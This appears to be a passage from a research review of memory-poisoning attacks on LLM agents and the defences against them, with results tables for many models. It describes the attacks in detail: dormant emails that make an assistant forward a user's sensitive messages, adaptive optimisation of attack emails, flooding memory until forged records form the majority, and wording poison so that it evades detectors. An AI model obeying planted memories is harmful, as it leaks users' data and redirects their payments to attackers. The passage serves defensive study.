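*A-MemGuard*'s abstract and 2026 conference page both report that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. Reductions of that size appear in the retrieval results for the health-records agent, where attack success fell from 100% to about 2%. The end-to-end reductions are smaller. Against AgentPoison, success fell from 100% to 6–36% on the health-records agent, depending on the model and retriever, and from 28–54% to 18–43% on a question-answering agent. Against an attack like MINJA, it fell from about 67% to about 25%.

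These are still large improvements in most cases, and the other defences that Wei and colleagues tested generally did worse. The effect on usefulness varied, with accuracy on ordinary questions rising by up to 14 points in some configurations and falling by up to 12 in others.

Retrieving more memories made the defence stronger. When the health-records agent retrieved eight memories instead of two, the attack's end-to-end success rate fell from 42% to 4% and accuracy rose from 47% to 66%, presumably because most of the additional memories were genuine.

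Other researchers have since tested A-MemGuard and found a higher cost. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, ran it on MPBench's cases with four models and measured recall on LoCoMo:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With A-MemGuard | Recall, no defence | With A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 27% | 13% | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11% | 7% | 50% | 20% |
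| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 19% | 44% | 20% |

In tests by Li, Kang and colleagues, A-MemGuard reduced attack success by between a fifth and a half, but two of the models lost more than half of their recall. These researchers were promoting a rival defence, but *MAFIA* (2026) found a similar problem using A-MemGuard's official code. On medical records, the check flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records retrieved in *MAFIA*'s own attack, along with 41% to 48% of the genuine ones. If an agent retrieved one poisoned record and three genuine ones, removing the flagged records would reduce the poison's expected share only from a quarter to about an eighth, and the agent would lose almost half of its genuine records on average.

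The type of memory probably explains part of this loss. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that consensus checks don't apply to memories made of separate facts, because these contain no lines of reasoning to compare. For example, a consensus check can't compare a user's allergy with their job or favourite restaurant. Li, Kang and colleagues used this kind of memory.

Sharma reports a much better result for a consensus check, with an attack success rate of 3.8% over 450 trials, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. Unlike A-MemGuard, this check compares the agent's answer with the answer the model gives without any memory, and uses the memory-free answer if they disagree. The questions were about an invented company, so the model couldn't know the right answers without memory. A true memory would cause the same disagreement as a false one, so this check is almost the same as blocking all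 memories.

### When the attacker supplies the majority

Wei and colleagues assume that nearly all of the memory is genuine, but an adaptive attacker can try to poison most of the memories retrieved for a particular task. The defence removes memories whose reasoning stands out from the rest, which works when one of four retrieved memories is poisoned. If three are poisoned, the defence removes the genuine one instead.

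Li, Kang and colleagues point out that reworded copies of one claim, spread over several web pages, can become the majority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that floods the memory store with forged records of reasoning until they form the consensus. According to the paper, A-MemGuard is effective against attacks that plant only a few entries, such as MemoryGraft, but not against this one. As with document retrieval, the attacker only has to outnumber the genuine memories that the agent retrieves.

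The same paper proposes a detector, SENTINEL, that looks for signs of forgery in the records instead of counting them. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), however, argues that defences that look for unusual entries, including A-MemGuard and *MEMSAD*, fail because an attacker can make a forged entry look ordinary. In its experiments, a representative defence of this kind failed when the attacker had taken over a component authorised to write to memory.

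Other detectors have also done poorly against poison written to look ordinary. *MemMorph* (2026) tested a perplexity filter, a classifier and a language-model auditor against forged experience records. The auditor helped most, reducing attack success by 24 points, but the attack still succeeded on more than half of the tasks. In Louck's experiments, a defence that scored memories by how trustworthy their content seemed let through 68% of laundered attacks. Once the agent has put the attacker's claim in its own words, the text looks like the agent's other notes.

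Counting copies could work better if the defence also checked where they came from. Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that coordinated poisoning shows up in metadata, the information stored alongside each memory, while existing defences examine only the content. If five notes recommend the same new payment address, it matters whether they came from five established customers over a year or from one unknown sender in an hour, but their text may be the same in both cases.

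## What do restrictions on untrusted memories cost in usefulness?

A developer can also restrict memories by source, regardless of content. Rewording a malicious memory then doesn't help the attacker, but the restriction applies equally to harmless content from the same source. In *Trojan Hippo*, Das, Piet and colleagues (2026) attacked an assistant and measured how much usefulness it lost under such restrictions.

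### An assistant that leaks what its user tells it

An attacker sends one email to someone who uses an AI email assistant. When the assistant reads the inbox, the attacker's text gets into its long-term memory. The text has no effect until the user brings up money, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

Das and colleagues gave the assistant one of four kinds of memory at a time:

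- An explicit list, which the assistant updates when someone asks it to remember something, and which the software loads in full at every turn.
- Mem0, which returns the ten extracted facts closest to the user's message.
- Transcript retrieval, which splits past conversations into short pieces and returns the closest eight.
- A sliding window, which keeps the whole history in context and cuts off the oldest text when there is no more room.

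The attacks were adaptive. For each combination of topic, memory and defence, one model proposed variants of the attack email, and the researchers' software ran the assistant on each variant. A second model scored the results and explained the failures, and the next round built on the better variants. The researchers then tested the best email on four new cases with different names and wording.

This table shows end-to-end success without a defence, when 100 harmless sessions separated the attack email from the sensitive topic:

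| Memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Transcript retrieval | 85% | 80% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% |

With Gemini, attacks worked about as well after 100 sessions as after none. The order of the sessions mattered more than their number. When the researchers shuffled them 20 times with the sliding-window memory, every attack succeeded in 14 of the orderings, but far fewer succeeded in the other six. Emails optimised against GPT-5-mini worked unchanged on GPT-5 in 70% of cases with transcript retrieval and 35% with the sliding window, but in at most 5% with the other two types of memory.

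### Four restrictions and one guarantee

Das and colleagues tested four defences:

- Save only the user's messages, and none of the assistant's replies or the emails it reads.
- Save nothing for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox.
- Limit each memory to 80 characters, so that an attack has trouble fitting into one entry.
- Apply an information-flow policy, which lets the assistant save and retrieve anything but restricts what it can do afterwards.

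The information-flow policy has four rules:

1. A session starts clean, and becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Every new memory gets the label of the session that produced it.
4. The software blocks sending, replying and forwarding in a tainted session.

Suppose, for contradiction, that the attack succeeds, so the assistant sends the user's message to the attacker in some later session. By rule 4, that session must be clean. But the attacker's text could enter memory only after the assistant had read the inbox, so rules 1 to 3 label that memory tainted. For the attack to work, the assistant had to retrieve that memory in the later session, which taints the session by rule 1 and contradicts rule 4.

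The proof doesn't depend on the model or the wording of the email, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has tried. It does depend on the developer's list of untrusted sources. If the assistant also read calendar invitations and the developer forgot to list them, a memory created from a poisoned invitation would be treated as clean. Like other checks on actions, the policy also doesn't prevent wrong answers.

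These rules are much blunter than those of FIDES, which can hide untrusted text from the main model. Here, once the assistant reads the inbox, it cannot send anything for the rest of the session.

### What each restriction breaks

To measure usefulness, Das and colleagues defined seven types of task and recorded the share completed when there was no attack. These are the results for Gemini with transcript retrieval:

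| Task | No defence | User's messages only | No saving after reading mail | 80 characters | Information-flow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall what the assistant suggested | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something from very long ago | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall details from a session that read mail | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
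| Reply to an email as the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using details from a session that read mail | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Reply using details from earlier clean sessions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | 99% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 71% |
| **Harmonic mean** | 99% | 70% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| **End-to-end attack success** | 85% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0% |

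The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The harmonic mean of seven scores is:

7 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₇)

Under the information-flow policy, five types of task still work almost perfectly and two don't work at all. The arithmetic mean of the seven scores is therefore 495/7, or 71%, but the harmonic mean is zero, because it approaches zero as any one score does, however good the others are.

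Saving only the user's messages and limiting entries to 80 characters both give an arithmetic mean of 89%, but their harmonic means are 70% and 88%, respectively. The harmonic means differ because saving only the user's messages concentrates nearly all the damage in one type of task, while the character limit spreads it over several. Once any type of task scores zero, the harmonic mean is also zero and can't reflect further damage. With Gemini, the sliding window has a harmonic mean of zero even without a defence, because it loses very old information. Adding the information-flow policy breaks two more types of task, but the harmonic mean stays at zero.

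Das and colleagues expected the policy to block the last type of task in the table, replying to an email with details from earlier sessions, but the policy scored 100% on it. The policy blocks every reply after the assistant has read the inbox, so the test tasks probably didn't require the assistant to read the inbox before replying. If the policy had blocked these tasks, its arithmetic mean would have been 56%.

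### The price of the last five points

Of all the combinations tested with Gemini, four are on the Pareto frontier for arithmetic mean usefulness and end-to-end success:

| Design | Mean usefulness | End-to-end attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript retrieval, no defence | 99% | 85% |
| Mem0, no defence | 94% | 80% |
| Transcript retrieval, user's messages only | 89% | 5% |
| Transcript retrieval, information-flow policy | 71% | 0% |

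Saving only the user's messages lowers usefulness by 10 points and attack success by 80 points. Moving from there to the information-flow policy lowers usefulness by another 18 points but attack success by only 5 more.

Those last five percentage points represent one successful attack, since each rate comes from 20 cases, four for each of the five topics. If the cases were independent and the true success rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. A measured rate of 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 14%. For one success in 20, the same method gives an upper limit of about 22%. The test therefore can't show that the policy is safer than saving only the user's messages.

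The real uncertainty is larger, because the four cases for each topic used the same optimised email. With Mem0 and no defence, the emails for four topics worked in every case and the email about identity documents never did, so the 20 cases are closer to five independent observations. Mem0's place on the frontier also depends on one case, since 80% is 16 successes out of 20 and 85% is 17.

With GPT-5-mini, the information-flow policy and saving only the user's messages both stopped every attack, but the policy kept 71% usefulness, compared with 84% for saving only the user's messages. The argument for the policy therefore rests on its proof rather than on these results.

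Saving only the user's messages didn't stop every attack, even though it should have kept the attacker's text out of memory. But one attack in 20 also succeeded against Gemini with no memory. The attack email may still have been in the inbox, where the assistant could read it again. The information-flow policy covers this route too, because reading the inbox taints the session.

### What the tests leave out

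The first gain in security looks like it sacrifices little usefulness, partly because of what the seven tasks measure. The two tasks that involve a session with the inbox open require the assistant to recall things the user said during that session, such as the budget for an event. An assistant that saved only the user's messages scored 100% on both. None of the seven tasks seems to require remembering something that appeared only in an email, such as a supplier's new address, so they would show little of the usefulness lost when an assistant can't save information from outsiders.

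*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) shows the same problem more clearly. It tested four memory defences on ordinary conversations from LoCoMo, with no attacker. One defence, a provenance check, was meant to block anything that didn't come from the user. But the test treated every message as the user's, so the check never blocked anything and didn't reduce usefulness.

None of Bhowmik's defences detectably reduced accuracy, but one, which used a model to re-examine each retrieved memory, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. An audit of 50 removals found that the memory's content justified only two. The agent retrieved ten memories per question, so it could probably often answer correctly without the withheld ones.

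### How often users need the blocked tasks

The policy's 71% gives each of the seven types of task equal weight, but nobody's work divides up like that. The five types that survive have an average score of 99%. If a share *b* of a user's tasks belongs to the two blocked types, usefulness is:

(1 − *b*) × 99%

With *b* at two sevenths, this gives the 71% in the table. Usefulness is about 94% if only 5% of the user's tasks are of the blocked types, and about 50% if half are.

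Das and colleagues looked for real figures on how people use email assistants and found no public data. They considered combining the mix of questions in LongMemEval with a study of office email in which about 38% of messages got a reply. They rejected this because researchers had designed the questions to cover different abilities, and the email study predated AI assistants. Instead, they made up three plausible profiles. Weighting Gemini's scores for transcript retrieval by these profiles gives:

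| Profile | Tasks blocked by the policy | User's messages only | No saving after reading mail | Information-flow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recall | 9% | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Balanced | 16% | 94% | 82% | 84% |
| Mostly email | 27% | 90% | 72% | 72% |

Without a defence, usefulness is about 99% for all three. The policy therefore lowers usefulness by 9 points for someone who mainly wants an assistant to remember things, and by 27 for someone who mainly wants it to answer email. For the first user, Das and colleagues recommend saving nothing after reading mail, but the policy is only one point less useful than that and comes with a guarantee.

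Finer rules might preserve more usefulness. *ZoneClaw* (2026) divides an OpenClaw agent's memory into zones and records each memory's content and what authority it has to guide later actions. No attack succeeded in eight tests run 15 times each, and the agent remained useful in 55 of 60 runs.

### Using the source as one factor in a judgement

The agent's developer could also have a model assess a memory's source along with its content. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tests one such defence, AM-Sentry, against an attack called GhostWriter, in which the attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false detail, such as a new address for a colleague. The researchers tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four models. On average, the agents saved the false detail to memory 98% of the time, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time.

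Wording the attack as a polite description made it hard to detect. A ChatGPT-based detector caught only 6% of these versions, compared with 85% of those written as commands.

AM-Sentry has a saving policy with three levels of strictness. At the first, a model simply judges whether a memory will be useful. At the second, the model scores the memory from 0 to 1 on its origin, its reliability, its type and its likely usefulness. The software then calculates:

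- Value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × reliability
- Vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

It saves the memory if its value is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6.

The note about copying invoices would probably pass. The scoring guide gives an email from a client 0.5 for origin and a preference 0.5 for type, so the note's vulnerability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Even a preference from an unknown source would score only 0.5. Under the guide's scores, a memory can fail this test only if it is an instruction from an untrusted or unknown source, or a workflow from an unknown one. A false bank account or email address passes regardless of who sent it, as long as the model rates it useful enough.

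This helps explain the second level's weak results against polite attacks. The write rate was still 71% or more with ChatGPT, depending on the memory system, and 70% to 84% with Gemini.

The third level is a seven-item checklist, including whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A second model looks for signs that the content has manipulated the first. This reduced the average write rate to 15% with three of the models. With the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was still 77%, apparently because this much smaller model couldn't apply the checklist reliably.

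AM-Sentry can also screen memories when they are retrieved. The screen drops any that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. With the screen and the strictest saving policy together, average end-to-end success was below 12% for the three stronger models and 20% for Llama.

The researchers measured usefulness on a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events. With A-MEM, the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the three stronger models, and the agent chose the right tool about as often as before. The loss was larger for Llama, which discarded many legitimate memories even at the first level. ExpeL, a memory system that learns from past attempts, also got worse as the policy became stricter.

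For a capable model, AM-Sentry therefore reduces usefulness much less than blocking every reply after the inbox has been opened. But it was tested against attackers who knew nothing about the defence, while *Trojan Hippo* optimised its attack emails against each defence. Such optimisation makes a large difference against defences without a guarantee. Against Gemini with an explicit list, optimised attacks succeeded 85% of the time under the 80-character limit, the same as with no limit. An attacker who knew AM-Sentry's formulas would present the poison as contact details, which the guide gives a type score of only 0.1.

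### Asking the user

When a policy blocks an action, the software can ask the user whether to allow it. This could let the agent complete tasks that the policy would otherwise prevent, if the questions aren't too frequent and the user answers them correctly.

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, measured how often an agent would have to ask the user to confirm a memory. The test simulates 60 sessions with an office assistant. The user states 20 details directly, and another 15 legitimate ones, such as a supplier's bank account, arrive only in outside documents. The software doesn't let an untrusted memory start an action until the user confirms it, and then treats it as the user's own statement.

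With no attacker present, each of the six models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without the defence. The figure is the same for every model because each had to check 15 outside details with the user, once each, over 105 requests. The number of questions therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, so an agent that pays the same supplier every month needs to ask only once.

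This works only if the user's answer stays trusted in the agent's memory. In another version, the software showed the models the trust labels but did not enforce them, and it merged entries on the same topic. Merging the user's answer with an untrusted entry could make the answer untrusted, so the agent asked again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges were about something the user had already supplied.

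Many agents already ask for approval before every consequential action, and source labels let them ask less often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counted the approvals needed for the tasks that an agent completed on AgentDojo. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES reduced it to 19. The paper's own design, PRUDENTIA, tells the agent about the policy in advance so that the agent can plan around it. PRUDENTIA completed 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent.

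PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user makes one decision instead of ten. But that decision covers everything in the email, so if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user misses it, the agent may carry it out.

### Who should approve?

Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user stops every attack. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of approver in *PerMIT*, using the *Trojan Hippo* tasks and four other models. As in FIDES, a separate reader handles the untrusted text. A gate then shows the approver the exact passage, its source and the user's original request. Jiang and colleagues prove that anything reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or accepted by the approver for that tool, and the proof of the core result is computer-checked.

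Each cell shows mean usefulness, followed by end-to-end attack success:

| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow policy, transcript retrieval | 47% / 0% | 53% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 67% / 0% |
| PerMIT, approver accepts everything | 97% / 0% | 93% / 10% | 91% / 10% | 89% / 0% |
| PerMIT, approver is always right | 97% / 0% | 93% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 89% / 0% |
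| PerMIT, the agent's own model approves | 93% / 0% | 88% / 0% | 91% / 0% | 83% / 0% |

Confirmation restored most of the usefulness that the information-flow policy had removed. Some of the improvement probably comes from PerMIT's better reader, since Sonnet with transcript retrieval and no defence scored only 86%.

We can learn less about the approvers from the security results, because hardly any attacks succeeded even when the gate accepted everything, and Jiang and colleagues didn't adapt the attacks to the approving models. Their rerun also recorded a 10% attack success rate for GLM-5 with Mem0 under the information-flow policy with an explicit list. The proof rules this out for a correct implementation, so their version of the policy or their way of counting successes must differ from the original.

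Human approvers have a poor record in related settings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

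People who do check can still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents working on code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

Better approval prompts might help. Research reviewed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests that people accept familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit, but that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line. A prompt that showed a bank account number and the email it came from would be much easier to judge.

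None of these studies tested whether people approve poisoned memories. Motwani simulated it by varying how often the user accepts a planted detail. Llama 4 Maverick, which almost always tried to use untrusted memories, produced the most prompts:

| Chance that the user approves a planted detail | Attack success with Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 15% |

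For the other five models, attack success never exceeded 4%, mostly because they declined to use untrusted memories and so gave the user little to approve by mistake. But the risk grows with each approval prompt. A user who wrongly approves one planted detail in ten has a 65% chance of approving at least one over ten prompts that contain them.

A wrong approval can also remain in effect after the user gives it. Motwani's software stores the approved detail as the user's own statement, which never expires, and PerMIT lets the agent reuse an approved value with the same tool without asking again. Louck's single-use authorisations avoid this, but require the user to answer approval requests more often.

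Motwani's simulated user always supplies the right detail immediately, but even a careful real user may not know it. If asked for a supplier's bank account number, they might copy it from the attacker's email.

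## Do more memory and stronger models lower the risk?

An agent that can't tell a supplier's real bank details from an attacker's can compare them with older records in its memory. If those records show two years of payments to the same account, an email announcing a new account stands out. More memory could therefore make an agent safer as well as more useful, especially if the model makes good use of it.

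### A history of ordinary requests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a version of this idea in 300 scenarios about email, coding, project management and finance. In each one, the user lets the agent handle a certain kind of request from a certain person, without listing what the permission excludes. That person makes one to ten requests that the permission covers, then asks for something it doesn't cover, such as deleting data. The researchers ran the scenarios with and without the permitted requests.

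| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

The history improved security without making the models noticeably less useful. With it, Sonnet 4.6 carried out about three quarters fewer out-of-scope requests, and Gemini 3 Pro only a quarter fewer. The models carried out 92% to 95% of permitted requests with or without it, so they hadn't just become more reluctant to act.

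However, this history was complete, genuine and already in the context window, whereas an agent with persistent memory would have to store and retrieve it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also warn that an attacker who shapes early interactions could change what the agent treats as allowed, then escalate. For example, someone who controlled a supplier's mailbox could spend a month asking for harmless delivery notes. When they then asked for other customers' invoices, the agent's memory would already contain many similar requests that it had granted.

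### Genuine memories compete with planted ones

In January 2026, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* tested whether MINJA, in which the attacker only asks the agent questions, still works when the agent already has memories. The test used a health-records agent whose users all share one memory store. The attacker tried to make it answer a question about one patient with another patient's data, using 50 different wordings. The table shows how often this worked.

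| Genuine memories at the start | Attack queries | Memories retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine memories, only two of them about the patient in question, stopped most of the attacks, and doubling the number of attack queries didn't help the attacker. (With three memories retrieved, it was Llama that stored about 99% of the poison without acting on it. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o-mini was 26%.)

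The last row helps explain why. The store held six genuine memories and four planted ones, ten in total, so the agent probably received all of them. Even so, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the store held only planted memories. The genuine memories seem to have outweighed the planted ones when both were in the context window, and to have mostly kept them out when the agent retrieved only three memories.

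This is a small experiment with one pair of patients and one question. The agent ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The planted records contained extra text about the second patient, which made them a poor match. An attacker who tailored the records to this search method would probably do better.

The paper suggests that a real hospital's millions of records would make the attack harder still. I doubt that size alone protects much, because PoisonedRAG usually succeeded even in a collection of millions of texts. Protection depends on how many genuine memories match the same request. In MemoryDojo, harmless conversations pushed poisoned memories out of the search results, and SMSR's bound also depends on the ratio of genuine to poisoned candidates. But an attacker can choose a subject the user has never discussed, such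 as a new supplier, so that no genuine memories compete with the planted note.

### Trust scores that nobody can calibrate

The same study tested a defence that gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. The score combines the model's own assessment with checks for dangerous code, known poisoning patterns and agreement with the right answer. A deployed agent wouldn't have the right answer to check against. Only memories with high scores enter the store. Their scores then fall with age, and retrieval ignores memories whose scores drop below a threshold.

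The researchers sent 101 poisoned queries to agents running on two models. With GPT-4o-mini, all 23 candidates that reached the scoring step, including harmless ones, scored 0.4 or less, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 82 of 151 candidates entered the memory with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned.

Careful threshold calibration, which the paper concludes is necessary, would not help with Gemini's scores. Every candidate scored either 1.0 or at most 0.4, so all thresholds in between give the same result, and none separates the 54 poisoned memories from the 28 harmless ones. Lowering scores with age would affect both groups equally.

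### Where stronger models resist

Those models are old and fairly weak. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six stronger ones in *Hidden in Memory*. The researchers added text to documents such as news articles and legal filings to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. They used one model to propose versions of a reusable attack template and another to explain why versions failed. The final template had to work across 700 combinations of document and goal. In 500 of these, the false memory was a preference, belief or personal detail. In the other 200, it was an instruction about the agent's actions, such as where to upload finished files.

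For the later stages, the researchers inserted the poisoned memories themselves, among genuine ones, so that each model faced the same number, and then started new sessions. The last two columns of the table cover action instructions when the user's new request was on a related subject.

| Model | False preferences stored | Action instructions stored | Retrieved, once stored | Acted on, once retrieved |
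|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Retrieval hardly varied between models, because a separate model chose which memories to retrieve in every case. The models differed most in what they stored. Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored an action instruction, but it acted on 60% of those retrieved, and it stored almost two thirds of the false preferences. GPT-5.5, the newer of the two OpenAI models, was barely more resistant than GPT-5.4.

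Pulipaka and colleagues also found that when the later request was related, end-to-end success ranged from 3% to 66% for action instructions and from 41% to 74% for false preferences, depending on the model. When the later request was unrelated, success never exceeded 5%.

Some of the resistance comes from the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored less poison when the researchers gave it instructions and document formats modelled on those of Claude or Gemini. Sonnet 4.6 stayed comparatively resistant to action instructions even in more permissive setups, so its training probably helps too.

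### Storing a rule and acting on it

Leong ran the false compliance rule against 29 hosted models in October 2026. In the first session, the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, which makes storage likely. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks for a draft of a status email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends the sensitive document to the attacker. These are some of the results:

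| Model | Attacker's address stored | Document leaked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
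| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Newer models generally did better, but not every version improved on the last. GPT-5 leaked the document once and resisted some of the *Trojan Hippo* emails optimised against GPT-5-mini, but its successor, GPT-5.1, leaked the document every time. The zeros for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 are misleading, because all three leaked the document in some runs when the user asked them to send the email.

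Retrieval offered no protection for those three models. In the runs with the draft request, the agent retrieved the address whenever it had stored it. Whether Sol and Haiku leaked the document varied with the wording they had stored. When the user asked for the email to be sent, they leaked it in 11 of the 17 runs where memory held a plain instruction to forward emails, and in none of the 23 runs where memory held a warning, a request to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 recorded the address only in security warnings. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a good model protects its later sessions by writing down its doubts.

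That protection can disappear if the agent doesn't choose what to save. GPT-5.6 Luna never stored the address in Leong's test, but when Yang and colleagues connected the same model to five memory systems, four of them stored nearly all of the poison. The attacks differed, but those systems also save material from each session automatically.

A model can also recognise an attack and still carry it out. When Leong asked GPT-5.1 to judge the malicious document, it flagged the document in all 50 trials. Acting as an agent, the same model stored the document's forwarding rule and obeyed it in every run. Marking the retrieved rule as unvalidated did not prevent a leak in any of 50 runs. A direct instruction not to act on forwarding rules from memory prevented every leak by GPT-5.1, but the smaller GPT-4.1-mini ignored it every time. A stronger model can make a developer's instruction effective,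 but the developer has to think of the instruction first, and this one would also block the user's genuine forwarding rules.

### Instructions already in trusted files

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that keep their memory in ordinary text files. In early trials, outside content didn't easily get an agent to change these files, though the paper gives no rate. The researchers therefore planted the harmful instructions themselves, as might happen if a user copied a configuration from a forum. The agent loaded one of the files automatically and could consult the other two while working.

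The first three columns of results show how often each attack worked in a single session, over ten trials. The last column shows how often the instruction was still in the files after three consecutive sessions, averaged over the three attacks.

| Model | Expose a secret key | Install a vulnerable package | Recommend a certain credit card | Instruction still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 87% |
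| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never exposed the key. But they usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement, and GPT-5.5 recommended the card every time. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but this doesn't show caution, because it accepted the instruction as legitimate and left the installation to the user. In one case it copied the instruction into a more trusted file.

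Opus 4.7 had the highest persistence rate because it was careful about editing the user's files. It identified the credit-card rule as a likely injection, ignored it and offered to delete it, but usually left it in place. If the user doesn't reply and later switches to a cheaper model, that model will load the same rule.

### The newest evidence

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) reports a similar test, run in October on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The planted files presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering. Each model completed up to 36 programming tasks with no planted file, with a moderate one and with a forceful one.

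The share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. Of 204 pairs of results with and without a file, 15 were secure only with the file and 15 only without it. But the test was too small to distinguish a change of five tasks in 36 from chance, so it could have missed a drop of 14 percentage points.

The files had an effect in some cases. In one, Sonnet 5.5 reported leaving out extra checks because of a request in the file, and the code was insecure. The other two models described the file as an attack in their reasoning in 18 sessions. Three of these sessions produced less secure code than without the file, and two produced more secure code.

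Other recent results also vary by model. When Li, Kang and colleagues ran MPBench's cases without defenses, Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted most attacks, but Qwen3.8-Flash did only somewhat better than the much older GPT-4o-mini. Resistance to poisoning has clearly improved in some cases, but a developer can't infer a model's resistance from its release date.

### Attackers can revise their text

A model may look safe in a test only because the attack was weak. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried an older attack that hides the false memory in an invented user review. GPT-5.5 stored only 4% of the false preferences delivered this way, compared with 99.8% of those delivered with the optimised template. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 0% and 64%.

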